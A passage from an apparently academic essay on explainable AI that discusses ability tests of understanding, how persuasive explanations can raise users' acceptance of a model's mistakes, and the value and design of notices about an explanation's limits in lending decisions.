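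They group the relevant abilities into six clusters, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest. The first is recognising what an output means, for example that a number is an applicant's rank. Next come assessing whether an output is acceptable and predicting what the system will do with other inputs, followed by intervening to change a result and explaining how it came about. The last is designing such a system. Nobody needs every ability. A rejected job applicant who suspects discrimination has to assess whether a protected characteristic influenced the decision, and if she wants to do better next time, she needs to know how to intervene. An auditor has to predict whether the system will stay fair, and a developer has to fix it if it doesn't.

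Fleisher's standard of understanding also supports ability tests, because it requires people to use the information in an explanation. But the result of an ability test depends on which questions it includes. Suppose someone reads that the small lending model approves applicants with sufficient income and low debt. If they apply that rule to every kind of applicant, they will be wrong about only one kind, those with sufficient income, high debt and a favoured postcode. A tester who left out this case, which shows that postcodes count, would record a perfect score for someone who couldn't contest the use of postcodes.

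People can also seem to understand when they have only guessed correctly. On a test of ten yes-or-no questions, about one person in 18 would get at least eight right by guessing. Speith and colleagues suggest testing people on a range of counterfactual cases to rule this out, and asking them to put an explanation in their own words to catch those who only repeat it.

They accept the objection that someone may understand a system and still fail a test, perhaps because the person can't express themselves well, but reply that anyone who wants to contest a decision needs the practical ability anyway. Maya Krishnan would go further and replace the concept of understanding with direct checks of whether a system is fair or safe. That is reasonable when the goal is a property of the system, but it works less well for the right to contest a decision, which an applicant can't exercise without some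 grasp of how the company made it.

Tests of whether explanations make people more accurate need the same care. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Without explanations, users accept 60 of its correct answers and 10 of its 20 mistakes, so they are right 70 times. With a persuasive explanation for every answer, they accept 76 correct answers and 19 mistakes, so they are right 77 times. Their accuracy has improved, but they now catch one mistake instead of ten. A hospital that measured only its doctors' accuracy would count this as a success, and it might be one on average, but the hospital would have lost most of the benefit of having a doctor check the model. Experimenters can detect this loss by including cases in which the model is wrong and reporting how often people reject its answer in those cases.

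### Telling users about the limits

The last part of Sullivan's SIDEs framework covers the explanation shown to users, and requires that they know the explanation's limits. Passengers can safely use the London Underground map because they know it doesn't show true distances. Perhaps a lender could protect applicants in a similar way by telling them that an explanation is an idealization.

None of the experiments on routes, movie reviews or fake product reviews tested a warning, so they are not evidence for or against using one. The closest comparison is the agent that gave no explanation and still changed some people's minds. That result supports removing empty explanations, but it doesn't show whether a warning would have protected people who had read one.

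A general notice may not help much. "This explanation is a simplification" is true of every explanation, so it doesn't help readers decide which parts to rely on. They might ignore it, or become equally suspicious of good and bad explanations. A lender that knows enough to give a more specific warning, that the explanation doesn't cover applicants from other postcodes, could instead say that the postcode counted, which would be shorter and more useful. Notices make most sense for limits that a lender can't state as a reason for its decision, such as the range of incomes over which it has tested the explanation.

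Researchers could settle much of this experimentally by randomly giving people no notice, a general one or a specific one, and then asking them to predict the model's decisions inside and outside the explanation's limits. A good notice would make people more cautious outside the limits but not inside them. A notice that lowered their confidence everywhere would be little better than telling them to ignore the explanation.

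A notice would also document that the lender knew about the method's weaknesses. A company that discloses these weaknesses in small print, and keeps using the method because customers rarely read that far, is by its own admission in Tekkesinoglu's grey area.

Even a notice that accurately states how often an explanation method matches the model can mislead. Popoola and Sheppard cite evidence that explanations tend to be less accurate for minority groups, partly because surrogates fit poorly where there are few similar cases to learn from. Suppose a method matches the model 97% of the time for nine-tenths of applicants and 77% of the time for everyone else. If the lender prints the 95% average on every letter, one applicant in ten will trust the explanation far more than they should. Separate figures would be fairer, but the lender would need enough test cases from the smaller group to measure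 them.
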